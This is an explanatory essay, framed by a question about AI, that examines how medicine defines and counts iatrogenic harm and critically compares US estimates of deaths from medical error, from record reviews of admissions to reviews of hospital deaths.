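# How much harm medicine's safety system accepts, and whether AI should be allowed as much

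## What medical harm is and how medicine's safety system works

Iatrogenic harm is injury or death that medical care causes, whether or not anyone made a mistake. Every health system causes some, even one with drug trials, licensed doctors and inspected hospitals. Some writers on artificial intelligence now cite medicine as a precedent, so how much harm remains despite these safeguards, and whether anyone has agreed to it, also matters outside medicine.

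Medicine has often used drugs without knowing how they work. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that clinicians gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and that after half a century of use it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. *Data over dialogue* (2025) adds penicillin, acetaminophen (paracetamol) and the SSRI antidepressants to the list. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues from such cases that if a doctor can be justified in prescribing an unexplained drug, a doctor could also be justified in relying on an AI system that is generally reliable but opaque. Medicine establishes that a drug works through randomised controlled trials, which assign patients by chance to the treatment or to a comparison. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023),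 the machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho asks whether deep-learning systems in general could go into use the same way. He still wants to know the mechanism where possible, since it helps researchers guess which patients a drug will help and avoid surprises later.

The inference depends partly on how safe medicine is. *To Err Is Human* (2000), a report by the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body to the US government, estimated that errors kill 44,000 to 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals. Some later estimates are several times higher. Interpreting these figures requires distinguishing several terms that people often use interchangeably.

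### Errors and injuries

The Institute of Medicine defines an error as either a failure to complete a planned action as intended or the use of a wrong plan to achieve an aim. Either kind can happen without hurting anyone. A nurse who picks up the wrong vial makes an error of execution. A doctor who treats the wrong disease makes an error of planning, even if every step of the treatment goes as planned.

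An adverse event is an injury caused by medical management rather than by the patient's illness. The term does not imply blame. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, a review of more than 30,000 discharges from New York hospitals in 1984, counted such an injury if it lengthened the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reproduces a case from the study in which a patient had a stroke during angiography, an X-ray examination of the blood vessels. The doctors had good reason to do the procedure and did it in the standard way, and the patient was not at high risk of a stroke, but the reviewers still recorded an adverse event.

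An adverse event is preventable if an error caused it, and negligent if the care also fell below the standard reasonably expected of an average physician qualified to treat that patient. In another of the Harvard cases, a doctor made a limited examination of the lower bowel of a man with rectal bleeding, found nothing, and kept reassuring him as the bleeding continued. Twenty-two months later, the man had colon cancer that had spread to his liver. Across the New York sample, reviewers attributed 58 percent of adverse events to error and 27.6 percent to negligence, so roughly half of the preventable injuries came from mistakes that did not meet the legal test for negligence.

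An adverse drug event is any injury from the use of a drug, including wrong use. The term "adverse drug reaction" covers only harmful effects of a drug used correctly at normal doses. The Institute of Medicine illustrates the difference with an antibiotic allergy. AHRQ's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019) describes a case in which a pharmacist catches a wrong dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

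| Case | Error? | Injury? | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with no history of allergy reacts to an antibiotic | No | Yes | Adverse drug reaction |
| A patient reacts to an antibiotic that a doctor prescribed without checking the record, which shows the allergy | Yes | Yes | Preventable adverse drug event |
| A doctor prescribes the wrong dose of heparin and the pharmacist catches it | Yes | No | Medication error, or potential adverse drug event |

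The glossary to the Institute of Medicine's *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) also uses "potential adverse drug event" for a wrong dose that reached the patient but happened to do no damage. A count of errors therefore includes many events that injured nobody, and it leaves out the many injuries that involved no error.

Authorities do not quite agree on what counts as an adverse drug reaction either. The World Health Organization defines it as a "noxious and unintended" response to a drug at the doses normally used, as quoted in an American College of Clinical Pharmacy (ACCP) chapter for pharmacists. On that wording alone, the patient with the recorded allergy had an adverse drug reaction too, since the dose was normal. The Expert Group on Safe Medication Practices' *Glossary of terms related to patient and medication safety* (2005) quotes a definition that excludes this patient, because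 it covers only injuries that occur without error. A total for "adverse drug reactions" may therefore include injuries caused by error, depending on the definition used, even when someone cites it as the toll of drugs that doctors used properly.

Applying the definitions takes judgement. In the usual approach, the Harvard method, a nurse screens a patient's records for warning signs, and physicians then decide whether care caused an injury and whether it could have been prevented. Even trained reviewers reach only moderate agreement on whether an adverse event took place, according to AHRQ, and they may also disagree about whether it was preventable. Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues (2018), in *The occurrence, types, consequences and preventability of in-hospital adverse events*, reviewed 25 studies that used the Harvard method or something close to it. The median share of patients with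 adverse events was 10 percent, with a range of 2.9 to 21.9 percent. The median share of events judged preventable was 51 percent, with a range of 34 to 83 percent. Both the hospitals and the review procedures varied, and Schwendimann and colleagues thought the studies too different to pool. Another method, the Global Trigger Tool, counts an injury even if it required only extra monitoring or treatment, but leaves out harm from care that staff failed to give. Studies using it have found rates of 7 to 40 percent.

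### The parts of the safety system

An assurance regime is the set of trials, approvals, licences, inspections and monitoring through which a field decides whether something is safe enough to use. American medicine divides this work among several bodies. The fullest description of them here comes from the Institute of Medicine, and both the description and its figures date from 1999.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug or device when it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended population and use. For a drug, the agency examines evidence that it is effective, and that it is safe when patients take it as intended. For a device, the agency either compares it with devices already on the market or looks for reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The FDA regulates manufacturers but not hospitals or clinicians, and it permits doctors to prescribe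 an approved drug for other conditions, which is called off-label use.

Some harms become known only after approval. Trials often enrol too few people to reveal a rare reaction or end too soon to reveal a slow one, and the participants may differ from the patients who later take the drug. The FDA therefore collects reports of injuries from products in use. Manufacturers must report suspected drug injuries, while doctors and patients can choose whether to do so. In the late 1990s the agency received about 235,000 reports a year on drugs and 80,000 to 85,000 on devices. It can respond by negotiating with the manufacturer, warning doctors, or acting to take the product off the market, but it may respond late. Five drugs left the market between September 1997 and September 1998, by which time almost 20 million people had been exposed to their risks.

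Doctors and nurses, unlike medical products, get their clearance from state licensing boards, which examine their qualifications at the start of their careers. In 1999 only physician assistants and emergency medical technicians had to show continuing competence after that. Doctors could seek certification from a specialty board, and many of these boards required renewal every seven to ten years, but certification was voluntary and did not assess skill in practice. Licensing boards also handle discipline, mostly in response to complaints. In 1998 they took 3.76 serious actions per 1,000 physicians, ranging from 0.85 in Louisiana to 15.40 in Alaska. Boards with more funding and staff tended to take more disciplinary actions, so the range probably reflects differences between boards at least as much as differences between doctors.

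The main check on hospitals was accreditation by a private body, the Joint Commission on Accreditation of Healthcare Organizations. It accredited about 85 percent of hospitals, for three years at a time, and 44 states accepted its evaluation as meeting some or all of their licensing requirements. Its standards covered patients' rights and care, leadership, information management, and the organisation of nursing and medical staff, and mostly concerned whether a hospital had the right arrangements in place. The Institute of Medicine found that many fully accredited organisations lacked even rudimentary systems for patient safety. Some doctors' offices and outpatient centres didn't need a licence.

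Hospital staff are supposed to report incidents so that the hospital can learn from them, but they report few. The Institute of Medicine describes a hospital where researchers identified 54 patients who had suffered an adverse drug event during six months of 1993. Staff had filed a report or called the pharmacy hotline for three of them. In a larger study, of 36,653 patients, a computer searched for indirect signs of adverse drug events, such as high drug levels in the blood or an order for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. The study found 731 adverse drug events, of which clinicians had reported 92. Voluntary reports can show what kinds of things go wrong but not how often, because usually nobody knows how many patients were at risk.

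Malpractice law applies after an injury, when a patient sues and the court considers whether the care met the professional standard. A claim would normally fail over a first allergic reaction, because nobody was at fault, or over an intercepted overdose, because nobody was hurt. The law also gives staff a reason not to report incidents, since lawyers may be able to obtain a hospital's records of its own errors. The Institute of Medicine concluded that the threat of a suit discourages disclosure.

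### What the trials leave out

A company must show what a new drug does to patients before it can sell it. The FDA makes no equivalent demand of a surgeon with a new way of closing a wound, unless the method depends on a new product, or of a hospital that changes its staffing or the way one shift hands patients over to the next. Licensing tests what the surgeon knows, and accreditation covers how the hospital organises itself. Researchers do run trials of surgical and nursing practice, and professional societies write guidelines (the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association had produced sixteen by 1999), but clinicians and hospitals do not generally have to show that a practice has succeeded in a trial before using it on patients.

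Much of the preventable injury arises in this untested part of medicine. When Leape and colleagues classified the preventable errors in the New York sample, 44 percent were technical errors, such as mistakes in performing an operation, 17 percent were errors in diagnosis, 12 percent were failures to prevent injury, and 10 percent were errors in the use of a drug. Trials don't examine most of the drug errors either, because approval rests on a drug's safety when people use it as intended. For example, staff had reported more than 100 mix-ups involving Celebrex, an arthritis drug, Cerebyx, which treats seizures, and Celexa, an antidepressant, and these could have happened even if each drug had performed perfectly in its trials. A death from a botched operation or a missed diagnosis is therefore weak evidence about whether trials can make an unexplained drug or AI system safe. It is better evidence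 about what happens when a field tests its practices much less closely than its products.

### Accepted harm and harm tolerated by default

Residual harm is the harm that remains despite the assurance regime, and there are two kinds. Accepted harm is harm that a responsible body foresaw and judged to be worth the benefit. When the FDA approves an antibiotic knowing that a few patients will have a first, unpredictable allergic reaction, those reactions are accepted harm. If a patient reacts to an antibiotic despite having the allergy on record, that is harm tolerated by default. Hospitals know that such mistakes keep happening, but no agency ever weighed a number of them against some benefit and approved it. Citing medicine's whole death toll as the amount of harm society has agreed to wrongly treats both kinds as accepted. The line between them can also move, because whether an injury counts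 as preventable depends on what medicine knows how to prevent. AHRQ gives the example of bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into large veins. After researchers published a short set of precautions against these infections, reviewers might have begun to judge all of them preventable, including ones they would earlier have considered an unavoidable risk of treatment.

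## How the estimates from 44,000 to 251,000 deaths were made

American death certificates are a poor guide to how many people die from medical care. Doctors and coroners give the cause of death as a code from the International Classification of Diseases, and few of its codes indicate an error. Makary and Daniel (2016), in *Medical error*, describe a young woman who was readmitted to hospital with vague symptoms after a successful transplant. Doctors ran extensive tests, some of them unnecessary. In one, a needle inserted to draw fluid from around her heart grazed her liver, damaging a blood vessel that later ruptured, and she died. Her death certificate gave a cardiovascular cause.

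Researchers therefore estimate the toll from hospital records. The best-known estimates start with a sample of hospital admissions, including patients who survived. Reviewers check the records for preventable adverse events and note which ones led to death. Researchers then multiply the resulting proportions by the number of admissions nationwide. Because few patients in the sample die from their care, the national total depends on a few difficult judgements, each of which may add thousands of deaths.

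### The Institute of Medicine's range

The Institute of Medicine took its proportions from two studies of this kind. The Harvard Medical Practice Study used a random sample from 51 randomly chosen hospitals in New York State. A second team used similar methods on 15,000 discharges from hospitals in Colorado and Utah in 1992. The two teams found similar rates of adverse events and attributed similar shares of them to error, but the events were about twice as likely to lead to death in New York. The Institute of Medicine suggested that health care might have changed between the studies, or that the states' patients and health systems might differ.

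| | New York, 1984 | Colorado and Utah, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions with an adverse event | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Adverse events that led to death | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| Adverse events due to error | 58% | 53% |
| Deaths these proportions imply among 33.6 million admissions | 98,000 | 34,000 |
| Published estimate | 98,000 | 44,000 |

*A New, Evidence-based Estimate of Patient Harms Associated with Hospital Care* (James, 2013) reconstructs the upper figure of 98,000 deaths. American hospitals had 33.6 million admissions in 1997. If 3.7 percent of them involved an adverse event, there were about 1.24 million adverse events. If 13.6 percent of those events led to death, there were about 169,000 deaths, and 58 percent of that is 98,000.

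The last step assumes that errors cause the same share of fatal adverse events as of all adverse events. Lucian Leape, a chief investigator on the Harvard study, thought the share was higher among deaths. According to Makary and Daniel, he argued in 1993 that 78 percent of the deaths were preventable, rather than 51 percent. Applying those percentages to the same 169,000 deaths would give about 132,000 and 86,000 preventable deaths.

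The same steps give about 34,000 deaths, not 44,000, when applied to the published proportions from Colorado and Utah. Sox and Woloshin (2000), in *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, reviewed the studies cited by the committee behind the report, along with related articles, and reported that the method behind the 44,000 was unknown. The discrepancy would disappear if 8.5 percent of preventable injuries in those states led to death, compared with 6.6 percent of all injuries, and about one in eleven of the negligent injuries did lead to death. But this explanation is a guess, and the committee does not appear to have made any such adjustment for New York, since the unadjusted proportions already give 98,000.

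Both figures are also based on few deaths, even though the samples were large. The published percentages imply about 150 deaths from adverse events in the New York sample and about 29 in the Colorado and Utah sample.

Sox and Woloshin accepted the rates of adverse events but doubted most of the later steps in the estimate. They wrote that the original studies had not defined a preventable adverse event, and that nobody had formally assessed how reliable the judgements of preventability were. They called the methods behind the figure of 98,000 deaths "highly subjective" and could not confirm the Institute of Medicine's range from the published literature.

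They may have been too harsh about the definition. Some months earlier, Richardson, Bisgard and Berwick (2000) had answered a similar criticism in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, pointing out that the Harvard team had asked its reviewers whether "a reasonably avoidable error" could have caused each event, and had defined an error as a mistake in performance or thought. So the reviewers did have a test, but it was loose because they had to judge only whether an error *could* have caused the injury. The test also didn't cover whether the patient would have survived without the error, which must be known to count preventable deaths.

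According to the Institute of Medicine, other critics thought the range was too low because the two studies left out injuries below a certain level of harm, required two reviewers to agree before calling an event preventable or negligent, and could include only errors that appeared in patients' records.

### James's estimate

James, a scientist and patient-safety activist, wanted to replace data that were by then nearly thirty years old. He found four reviews of American records from 2002 to 2008, all based mainly on the Global Trigger Tool. As in the Harvard method, physicians reviewed what an initial screening had flagged, such as an order to stop a drug or an abnormal laboratory result.

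The most nationally representative of the four came from the Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services in 2010. It covered Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Investigators randomly selected 780 of the roughly one million Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008, and physicians concluded that an adverse event had contributed to the deaths of 12. Seven of the deaths involved drugs, two bloodstream infections, two aspiration (inhaling food or fluid into the lungs), and one pneumonia from a ventilator. The Inspector General extrapolated this 1.5 percent rate to 15,000 deaths a month, or 180,000 a year.

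The 180,000 includes every death to which an adverse event contributed, preventable or not. The physicians judged 44 percent of the serious adverse events preventable. James wrote that the Inspector General gave no separate percentage for the fatal ones, but their descriptions suggested to James that most were preventable. If 44 percent of the deaths were preventable, that would be about 79,000 preventable deaths a year among Medicare patients.

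Classen and colleagues reviewed 795 admissions to three tertiary hospitals, which treat unusually complex illnesses. They didn't formally assess preventability because they believed all adverse events were preventable. To see whether harm was falling, Landrigan and colleagues reviewed 2,341 admissions to ten hospitals in North Carolina, where hospitals had made a particular effort to improve safety. The remaining review was a pilot for the Inspector General's report and covered 278 Medicare stays in two counties.

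James combined the samples into 4,252 records, in which reviewers had linked 38 deaths to adverse events, a rate of 0.89 percent. He estimated that 69 percent were preventable by averaging the figures from the three larger reviews (44, 63 and 100 percent). He applied both percentages to the 34.4 million hospital discharges of 2007, which gave 210,000 deaths a year. Classen and colleagues believed the 100 percent figure but did not measure it. Without it, the average would fall to 53.5 percent and the estimate to about 164,000.

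James argued that 210,000 was a minimum because hospital records omit many errors and the Global Trigger Tool misses others even when the evidence is in the record. He therefore doubled it and added 20,000 for missed diagnoses, giving 440,000, which he also describes as "more than 400,000".

### Makary and Daniel's average

Makary and Daniel used three of the same reviews, leaving out the pilot. Their fourth source was *Patient Safety in American Hospitals* (2004), a report from HealthGrades, a company that sells hospital ratings. From each source they calculated the percentage of admissions that ended in a preventable death: 0.71 for HealthGrades, 0.62 for the Inspector General, 1.13 for Classen and colleagues, and 0.38 for Landrigan and colleagues. They multiplied the average, 0.71 percent, by the 35,416,020 hospital admissions of 2013 to get 251,454 deaths. They compared this with the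 official ranking of causes of death and concluded that medical error came third, after heart disease and cancer.

| Source | What it covered | Deaths linked to adverse events | Share taken as preventable | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landrigan and colleagues | 2,341 admissions, North Carolina | 14 | 63% | James; Makary and Daniel |
| Inspector General, 2010 | 838 stays by 780 Medicare patients | 12 | 44% | James; Makary and Daniel |
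| Classen and colleagues | 795 admissions, three tertiary hospitals | 9 | 100% (assumed) | James; Makary and Daniel |
| Inspector General, pilot | 278 Medicare stays, two counties | 3 | Not assessed | James |
| HealthGrades | Billing data on 37 million Medicare stays | 263,864 over three years | 100% (assumed) | Makary and Daniel |

The HealthGrades figure is much larger than the others because it came from billing data rather than a review of individual records. HealthGrades used software to search Medicare claims from 2000 to 2002 for 16 kinds of incident, such as pressure ulcers and sepsis after surgery. It then attributed deaths to those incidents, mostly using other researchers' estimates of how much each kind raises the risk of dying.

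HealthGrades treated two of the 16 kinds of incident differently, attributing every death among those cases to the incident. One is "failure to rescue", which is meant to identify patients whose complications the hospital did not diagnose and treat in time, but counts only patients who died. It accounts for 187,289 deaths over the three years. The other is unexpected death among low-risk patients, which accounts for 10,603. Together they make up three-quarters of the HealthGrades total. The remaining 14 kinds account for 65,972 deaths, or about 22,000 a year.

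In a letter to the *BMJ*, *Re: Medical error* (2016), James objected to how the average was calculated. He argued that the North Carolina review should count three times as much as each of the other two record reviews, because it covered about three times as many admissions. Weighting the reviews this way and leaving out HealthGrades reduces the total from 251,000 to 205,000. He also thought the number of admissions should come from 2007, within the period of the records, because rates of harm might have changed by 2013. He still agreed that medical error was the third leading cause of death.

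### Problems with the higher estimates

Shojania and Dixon-Woods, writing as editors of *BMJ Quality & Safety*, made the most detailed criticism in *Estimating deaths due to medical error* (2016). They pointed out that Makary and Daniel had averaged other researchers' results without an established method for combining studies, and had not discussed the errors that extrapolation can introduce. Makary and Daniel had cited James's similar estimate in support of their own, but the two estimates draw mostly on the same sources, so their agreement is little extra evidence for either.

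The researchers who reviewed the records wanted to know how often care harms patients. According to Shojania and Dixon-Woods, these researchers had no stated method for deciding whether an injury had caused a later death. Suppose a man is in intensive care with sepsis and failing organs. A doctor gives him an antibiotic he has reacted to before, and he develops a rash, which is a preventable adverse event. But if the doctor changes the drug and the man dies of organ failure a week later, the error probably did not kill him.

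The example is a little unfair to the reviewers, because they graded injuries on a scale whose highest category was for events that contributed to the patient's death, and a rash would not normally belong there. But "contributed" is a weak condition. The same category could include a fall that hastened the death of someone who would have died that week anyway and an overdose that killed a healthy person.

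Billing data make it even harder to identify the cause of death, because the patients most likely to suffer complications were often already the most likely to die. Shojania and Dixon-Woods cite an analysis of *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection that patients often catch in hospital. Patients who later developed it had a baseline risk of death of 8.0 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for patients who never did. Anyone who only compared death rates in the two groups would attribute to the infection some deaths that the underlying illness caused.

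The samples in the record reviews are also very small for estimating national deaths. If the Inspector General's 780 patients were a simple random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 12 deaths among them would run from about 6 to 21, or roughly 95,000 to 320,000 deaths a year among Medicare patients. This range allows for chance but not for any mistakes by the reviewers. The problem is worse with Classen and colleagues' study, which found nine deaths in three hospitals. When Makary and Daniel extrapolate from it to the whole country, each of those deaths represents about 44,500 deaths a year, slightly more than the Institute of Medicine's lower estimate of 44,000.

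Those patients were not typical of everyone who goes into hospital either. Childbirth is the most common reason for an American hospital stay, at about a tenth of the total, and few Medicare patients give birth. Yet James applied death rates that came partly from Medicare patients to all admissions, and so did Makary and Daniel. James knew that Medicare patients and patients in tertiary hospitals were likely to have above-average death rates. But he expected the North Carolina hospitals, which supplied more than half of his records, to fall below the national average because of their work on safety, so he thought the combined rate was reasonable.

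This only partly answers the objection. According to Shojania and Dixon-Woods, extrapolating from North Carolina still applies the risks of medical and surgical patients to much safer kinds of admission, such as psychiatric care, rehabilitation and stays of less than 24 hours. The Institute of Medicine's figures are less open to this objection, because the Harvard team and its successors sampled discharges from hospitals across whole states instead of concentrating on elderly or unusually ill patients.

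Shojania and Dixon-Woods also compared the estimates with the number of people who die in American hospitals, about 700,000 a year. If errors caused 251,454 of these deaths, they would account for more than a third of the total, which Shojania and Dixon-Woods thought most health professionals would find hard to believe. Professional experience is not very strong evidence, since a doctor may never learn that an error contributed to a death, as the case of the transplant patient suggests. Reviewers who start with deaths and judge which were preventable provide better evidence. Their results suggest a toll of just over 22,000 a year, according to a pooled analysis of eight studies described by Hathaway (2020) in *Estimates of preventable hospital deaths are too high, new study shows*.

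One of their comparisons seems to rest on a mistake. They credit HealthGrades with an estimate of 389,576 preventable deaths a year, and say this would be over half of all hospital deaths. The number appears in Makary and Daniel's table, but HealthGrades estimated 575,000 deaths nationally over three years, or about 192,000 a year. That would be roughly a quarter of hospital deaths, which is still a large share to base on a method with these weaknesses.

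### Harm missing from the records

James's main defence is that any count from hospital records must be too low. His strongest evidence is a study by Weissman and colleagues of 998 patients treated in Massachusetts hospitals in 2003. Nurses and doctors found 11 serious preventable adverse events in the records. When the researchers interviewed the patients 6 to 12 months after discharge, they identified 21 more. James considered it cautious to only double his estimate, because the total of 32 events was nearly three times the number found in the records.

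The study is good evidence that records are incomplete. The Institute of Medicine had already described two studies that combined records with other information, such as reports from staff, and found higher rates of harm than reviews of records alone. James also cites a survey in which nearly two-thirds of cardiologists admitted they had recently declined to report at least one serious error they knew of first-hand. An error that nobody reports may well be missing from the record too.

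The Massachusetts interviews are much weaker evidence about deaths. Only patients who had survived could be interviewed, so their answers cannot show how many fatal errors the records had missed. Nine of the 21 additional events, including six wound infections, also happened after the patients had gone home, so the hospital might not have had any record of them. James's doubling assumes that records miss at least one fatal injury for every one they contain, which may be true, but the interviews do not establish it.

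James's addition of deaths from missed diagnoses is easier to defend. He started from a published estimate that missed diagnoses kill 40,000 to 80,000 Americans a year, took the lower figure, and assumed that half of those deaths occurred in hospital, which added 20,000. Shojania had himself estimated that about 5 percent of deaths in American hospitals involved a missed diagnosis that might have changed the outcome if doctors had caught it. With 700,000 hospital deaths a year, that is about 35,000, more than James added. Reviewers often cannot find such cases in the records because few hospitals perform many autopsies.

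Even so, Shojania and Dixon-Woods reject adding up separate estimates for each type of error. The same patient may have a missed diagnosis, a drug error and a treatment that departs from the guidelines, so researchers who add up the deaths attributed to each type can count one death several times.

James was also concerned about patients who die because they did not receive a treatment, such as beta-blockers, which slow the heart. He cites an estimate that about 100,000 people with heart failure died prematurely each year in the late 1990s because they were not taking beta-blockers, although a trial had shown the drugs' value in 1982. That trial tested one of these drugs, propranolol, in patients who had just had a heart attack, which is a different condition from heart failure. In their reply, *Estimating preventable hospital deaths* (2017), Shojania and Dixon-Woods agreed that errors of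 omission are hard to detect, but said that beta-blockers were not a straightforward example of deficient practice, despite the positive results of some early studies. Whether withholding a drug was an error depends on what the evidence showed at the time for that kind of patient.

The disagreement is partly about what it means for an error to kill someone. In his letter to the *BMJ*, James wrote that people often die of more than one cause, and that ranking medical error beside heart disease and cancer may mislead because many deaths belong in both categories. He preferred to say that preventable mistakes in hospitals hasten about a sixth of all American deaths, including many that occur long after the patient has gone home. He acknowledged that people would disagree on what counts as a hastened death. On this reading, his figure of 440,000 is not directly comparable with an estimate of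 how many hospital patients would have survived with better care. It could include people who lost decades of life and people who lost a few days, without separating the two.

### The estimates in 2026

People who cite the figures publicly now mostly leave out these qualifications. Kiani (2026) wrote in a September *Fortune* article, *We could cut 180,000 preventable hospital deaths a year*, that medical errors contribute to roughly 250,000 American deaths a year, behind only heart disease and cancer. Kiani founded the medical-technology company Masimo and the Patient Safety Movement Foundation, which campaigns for hospitals to adopt a set of safety practices. He wrote that if every hospital adopted all the proven practices, deaths could fall from about 200,000 a year to as few as 20,000.

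Kiani cites a report by the Inspector General, which he dates to 2011, for the figure of 200,000. He probably means the 2010 report, which estimated 180,000 deaths among Medicare patients but did not determine how many were preventable. The 180,000 in his headline is a different number, which comes from subtracting 20,000 from 200,000.

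## How many hospital deaths could have been prevented

The estimates of around 200,000 deaths all start with hospital admissions. Other researchers start with a series of patients who died in hospital, and ask experienced doctors to judge from the records whether better care would have saved each one.

Reviewers who start with deaths rather than admissions have many more deaths to judge. One English team reviewed 3,400. These reviewers also judge directly whether the patient could have been saved, which the reviewers of admissions did not do.

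### How long the patient would have lived

A death is preventable if the patient would probably have survived with better care, but researchers differ on how long the patient would have had to survive. Imagine a woman with advanced heart failure who catches pneumonia in hospital and dies after staff start her antibiotics a day late. With prompt treatment she would probably have gone home, but her heart failure might have killed her within weeks. Researchers who require only survival until discharge would count her death as preventable, but those who require survival for three months might not.

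Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer applied both tests in *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors* (2001), for which physicians reviewed 111 deaths at seven US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. The reviewers thought that optimal care could have prevented 22.7 percent of the deaths, and rated 6 percent probably or definitely preventable, according to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*. But Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5 percent of the patients would have "survived intact for 3 months", in the words of Leape's *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (2001). Newspapers used the percentages to estimate a national toll of 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year.

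Half a percent of 111 patients is about half a patient, so the figure is a statistical estimate, not a count. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016) explain in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* that the sample came from a larger study of abnormal laboratory results, so it included an unusually high share of patients who might have suffered an adverse event. Hayward and Hofer had also removed 66 of the original 179 deaths because the patients had advanced cancer or had come into hospital for comfort or palliative care. Both choices should have raised the proportion of preventable deaths, which makes the low result more striking.

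### How disagreement between reviewers raises the count

Reviewers often disagree about whether a death was preventable, and their mistakes can inflate the count. Suppose better care would have saved 10 of 1,000 patients who died. A reviewer might correctly identify 9 of them and wrongly label only 5 percent of the other 990 deaths as preventable. That reviewer would report nearly 60 preventable deaths, about six times the true number. Because so many of the deaths were unpreventable, misjudging even a small share of them adds more to the count than missing a few preventable deaths removes.

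The same thing happens when reviewers give each death a score from 0 to 100 for the chance that better care would have prevented it. Most deaths score close to zero. Random variation will push some of these above 50, the usual threshold for calling a death preventable, but there are few deaths above 50 that could fall below it.

Manaseki-Holland and colleagues measured how much inconsistent judgments by reviewers affected the ratings in Hayward and Hofer's 383 reviews and in a British set of 653 reviews, which covered 191 patients over 65 admitted to hospital with breathing problems. In each set, reviewers rated the death probably or definitely preventable in about 9 percent of reviews. Only about a quarter of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the patients. The rest arose because some reviewers were stricter than others and because ratings were inconsistent from one review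 to the next. When the researchers used a statistical model to remove this variation, the share of deaths that a typical reviewer would call probably preventable fell below 1 percent.

This adjustment could also go too far, because it treats disagreement among reviewers as error. If one reviewer notices a fatal drug interaction that three others overlook, the typical judgement will be that nobody could have prevented the death.

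Counting only the deaths that score above 50 percent can make the total too low. If 100 patients each had a 20 percent chance of surviving with better care, better care would save about 20 of them, yet none of the deaths would count as preventable. The average score was 17.5 percent in the British reviews and 12.4 percent in the American ones. If these were real probabilities, better care would have saved far more than 1 percent of the patients. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues argue that nobody has shown that the scores are real probabilities. Doctors are not very good at estimating a patient's chances, and they judge care more harshly when they know that it ended badly. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues think that researchers should not use the scores to count preventable deaths at all, though the scores may still put the deaths in roughly the right order, from least to most preventable. If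 they are right, the adjusted figure of under 1 percent is no more reliable as a death toll than the raw 9 percent.

### From English hospitals to an American total

The largest of these studies comes from England. For *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (2015), Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues recruited 67 doctors to review 100 randomly selected deaths at each of 34 hospital trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals. The sample combined 1,000 deaths from 2009, which the team had already reported in a smaller study, with 2,400 from 2012 and 2013. The reviewers looked for any harm that had contributed to each death, including harm from a missed diagnosis or treatment that staff failed to give, and then judged how likely better care was to have prevented the death.

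They judged 123 of the 3,400 deaths, or 3.6 percent, more than 50 percent likely to have been avoidable, including four they considered definitely avoidable. They thought another 216 deaths might have been avoidable, but put the likelihood at 50 percent or less.

The proportion of deaths judged avoidable fell from 5.2 percent in 2009 to 3.0 percent in the later sample. Care may have improved, but Hogan and colleagues also suggest that the later patients were sicker, that reviewers were more aware of orders not to resuscitate, and that doctors may have grown more reluctant to criticise one another. They had also reworded the question about avoidability. Applied to all American hospital deaths, the two percentages would give about 37,000 and 21,000 avoidable deaths a year, so changes in the patients, the reviewers or the wording can greatly affect the estimate.

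The reviewers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.45 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. To reduce false alarms, an expert discussed every potentially avoidable death with the reviewer. Outside a random sample of 486 cases, no one reviewed a death again if the first reviewer saw no problem, so the procedure was better at removing doubtful cases than at finding missed ones.

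Rodwin, Bilan and colleagues (2020), in *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients*, used reviews like these to estimate an American total. They pooled eight studies covering 12,503 random or consecutive hospital deaths and found that reviewers had judged 3.1 percent preventable, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.2 to 4.1 percent. About 715,000 Americans die in hospital each year, so they estimated 22,165 preventable deaths a year, with the confidence interval giving a range of about 16,000 to 29,000. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) reviewed a wider set of 23 studies and found that the middle half of the results since 2008 fell between 3 and 6 percent, which would be about 21,000 to 43,000 American deaths a year.

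Rodwin and colleagues also estimated that 7,150 of the preventable deaths were of patients who would have been expected to live more than three months. This estimate is much less certain because only two studies had considered life expectancy. They found that such deaths made up 0.5 and 1.0 percent of hospital deaths, and 7,150 is 1.0 percent of 715,000. The lower result matches Hayward and Hofer's. The higher one appears to come from *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017).

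Kobewka and colleagues studied all 480 deaths over three months at the Ottawa Hospital in Canada. A nurse and a doctor summarised each case, and four other doctors then scored it from 0 to 100 for the chance that standard care would have kept the patient alive until discharge. About 80 percent of the scores were zero. A statistical model classed 31 deaths as "possibly preventable", though any one reviewer still had a 50 percent chance of scoring a death in this group at 25 or less. At least half of the reviewers thought that five of these 31 patients would probably have been alive three months later. The national figure of 7,150 therefore seems to depend on these five patients.

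### Objections to the low estimates

All eight of the pooled studies come from Europe or Canada. In *Preventable Hospital Mortality* (2018), Kavanagh, a doctor who chairs the patient-safety group Health Watch USA, objects that American health care is unusually fragmented, and that nobody would judge the safety of American airlines by the records of foreign ones. The objection has merit, because there was no comparable American study to include. The older American results also vary widely. In *Preventable deaths* (1988), Dubois and Brook reported that reviewers thought better care would probably have prevented 27 percent of 182 deaths from heart attack, stroke or pneumonia, but the researchers had chosen conditions in which they expected to find preventable deaths.

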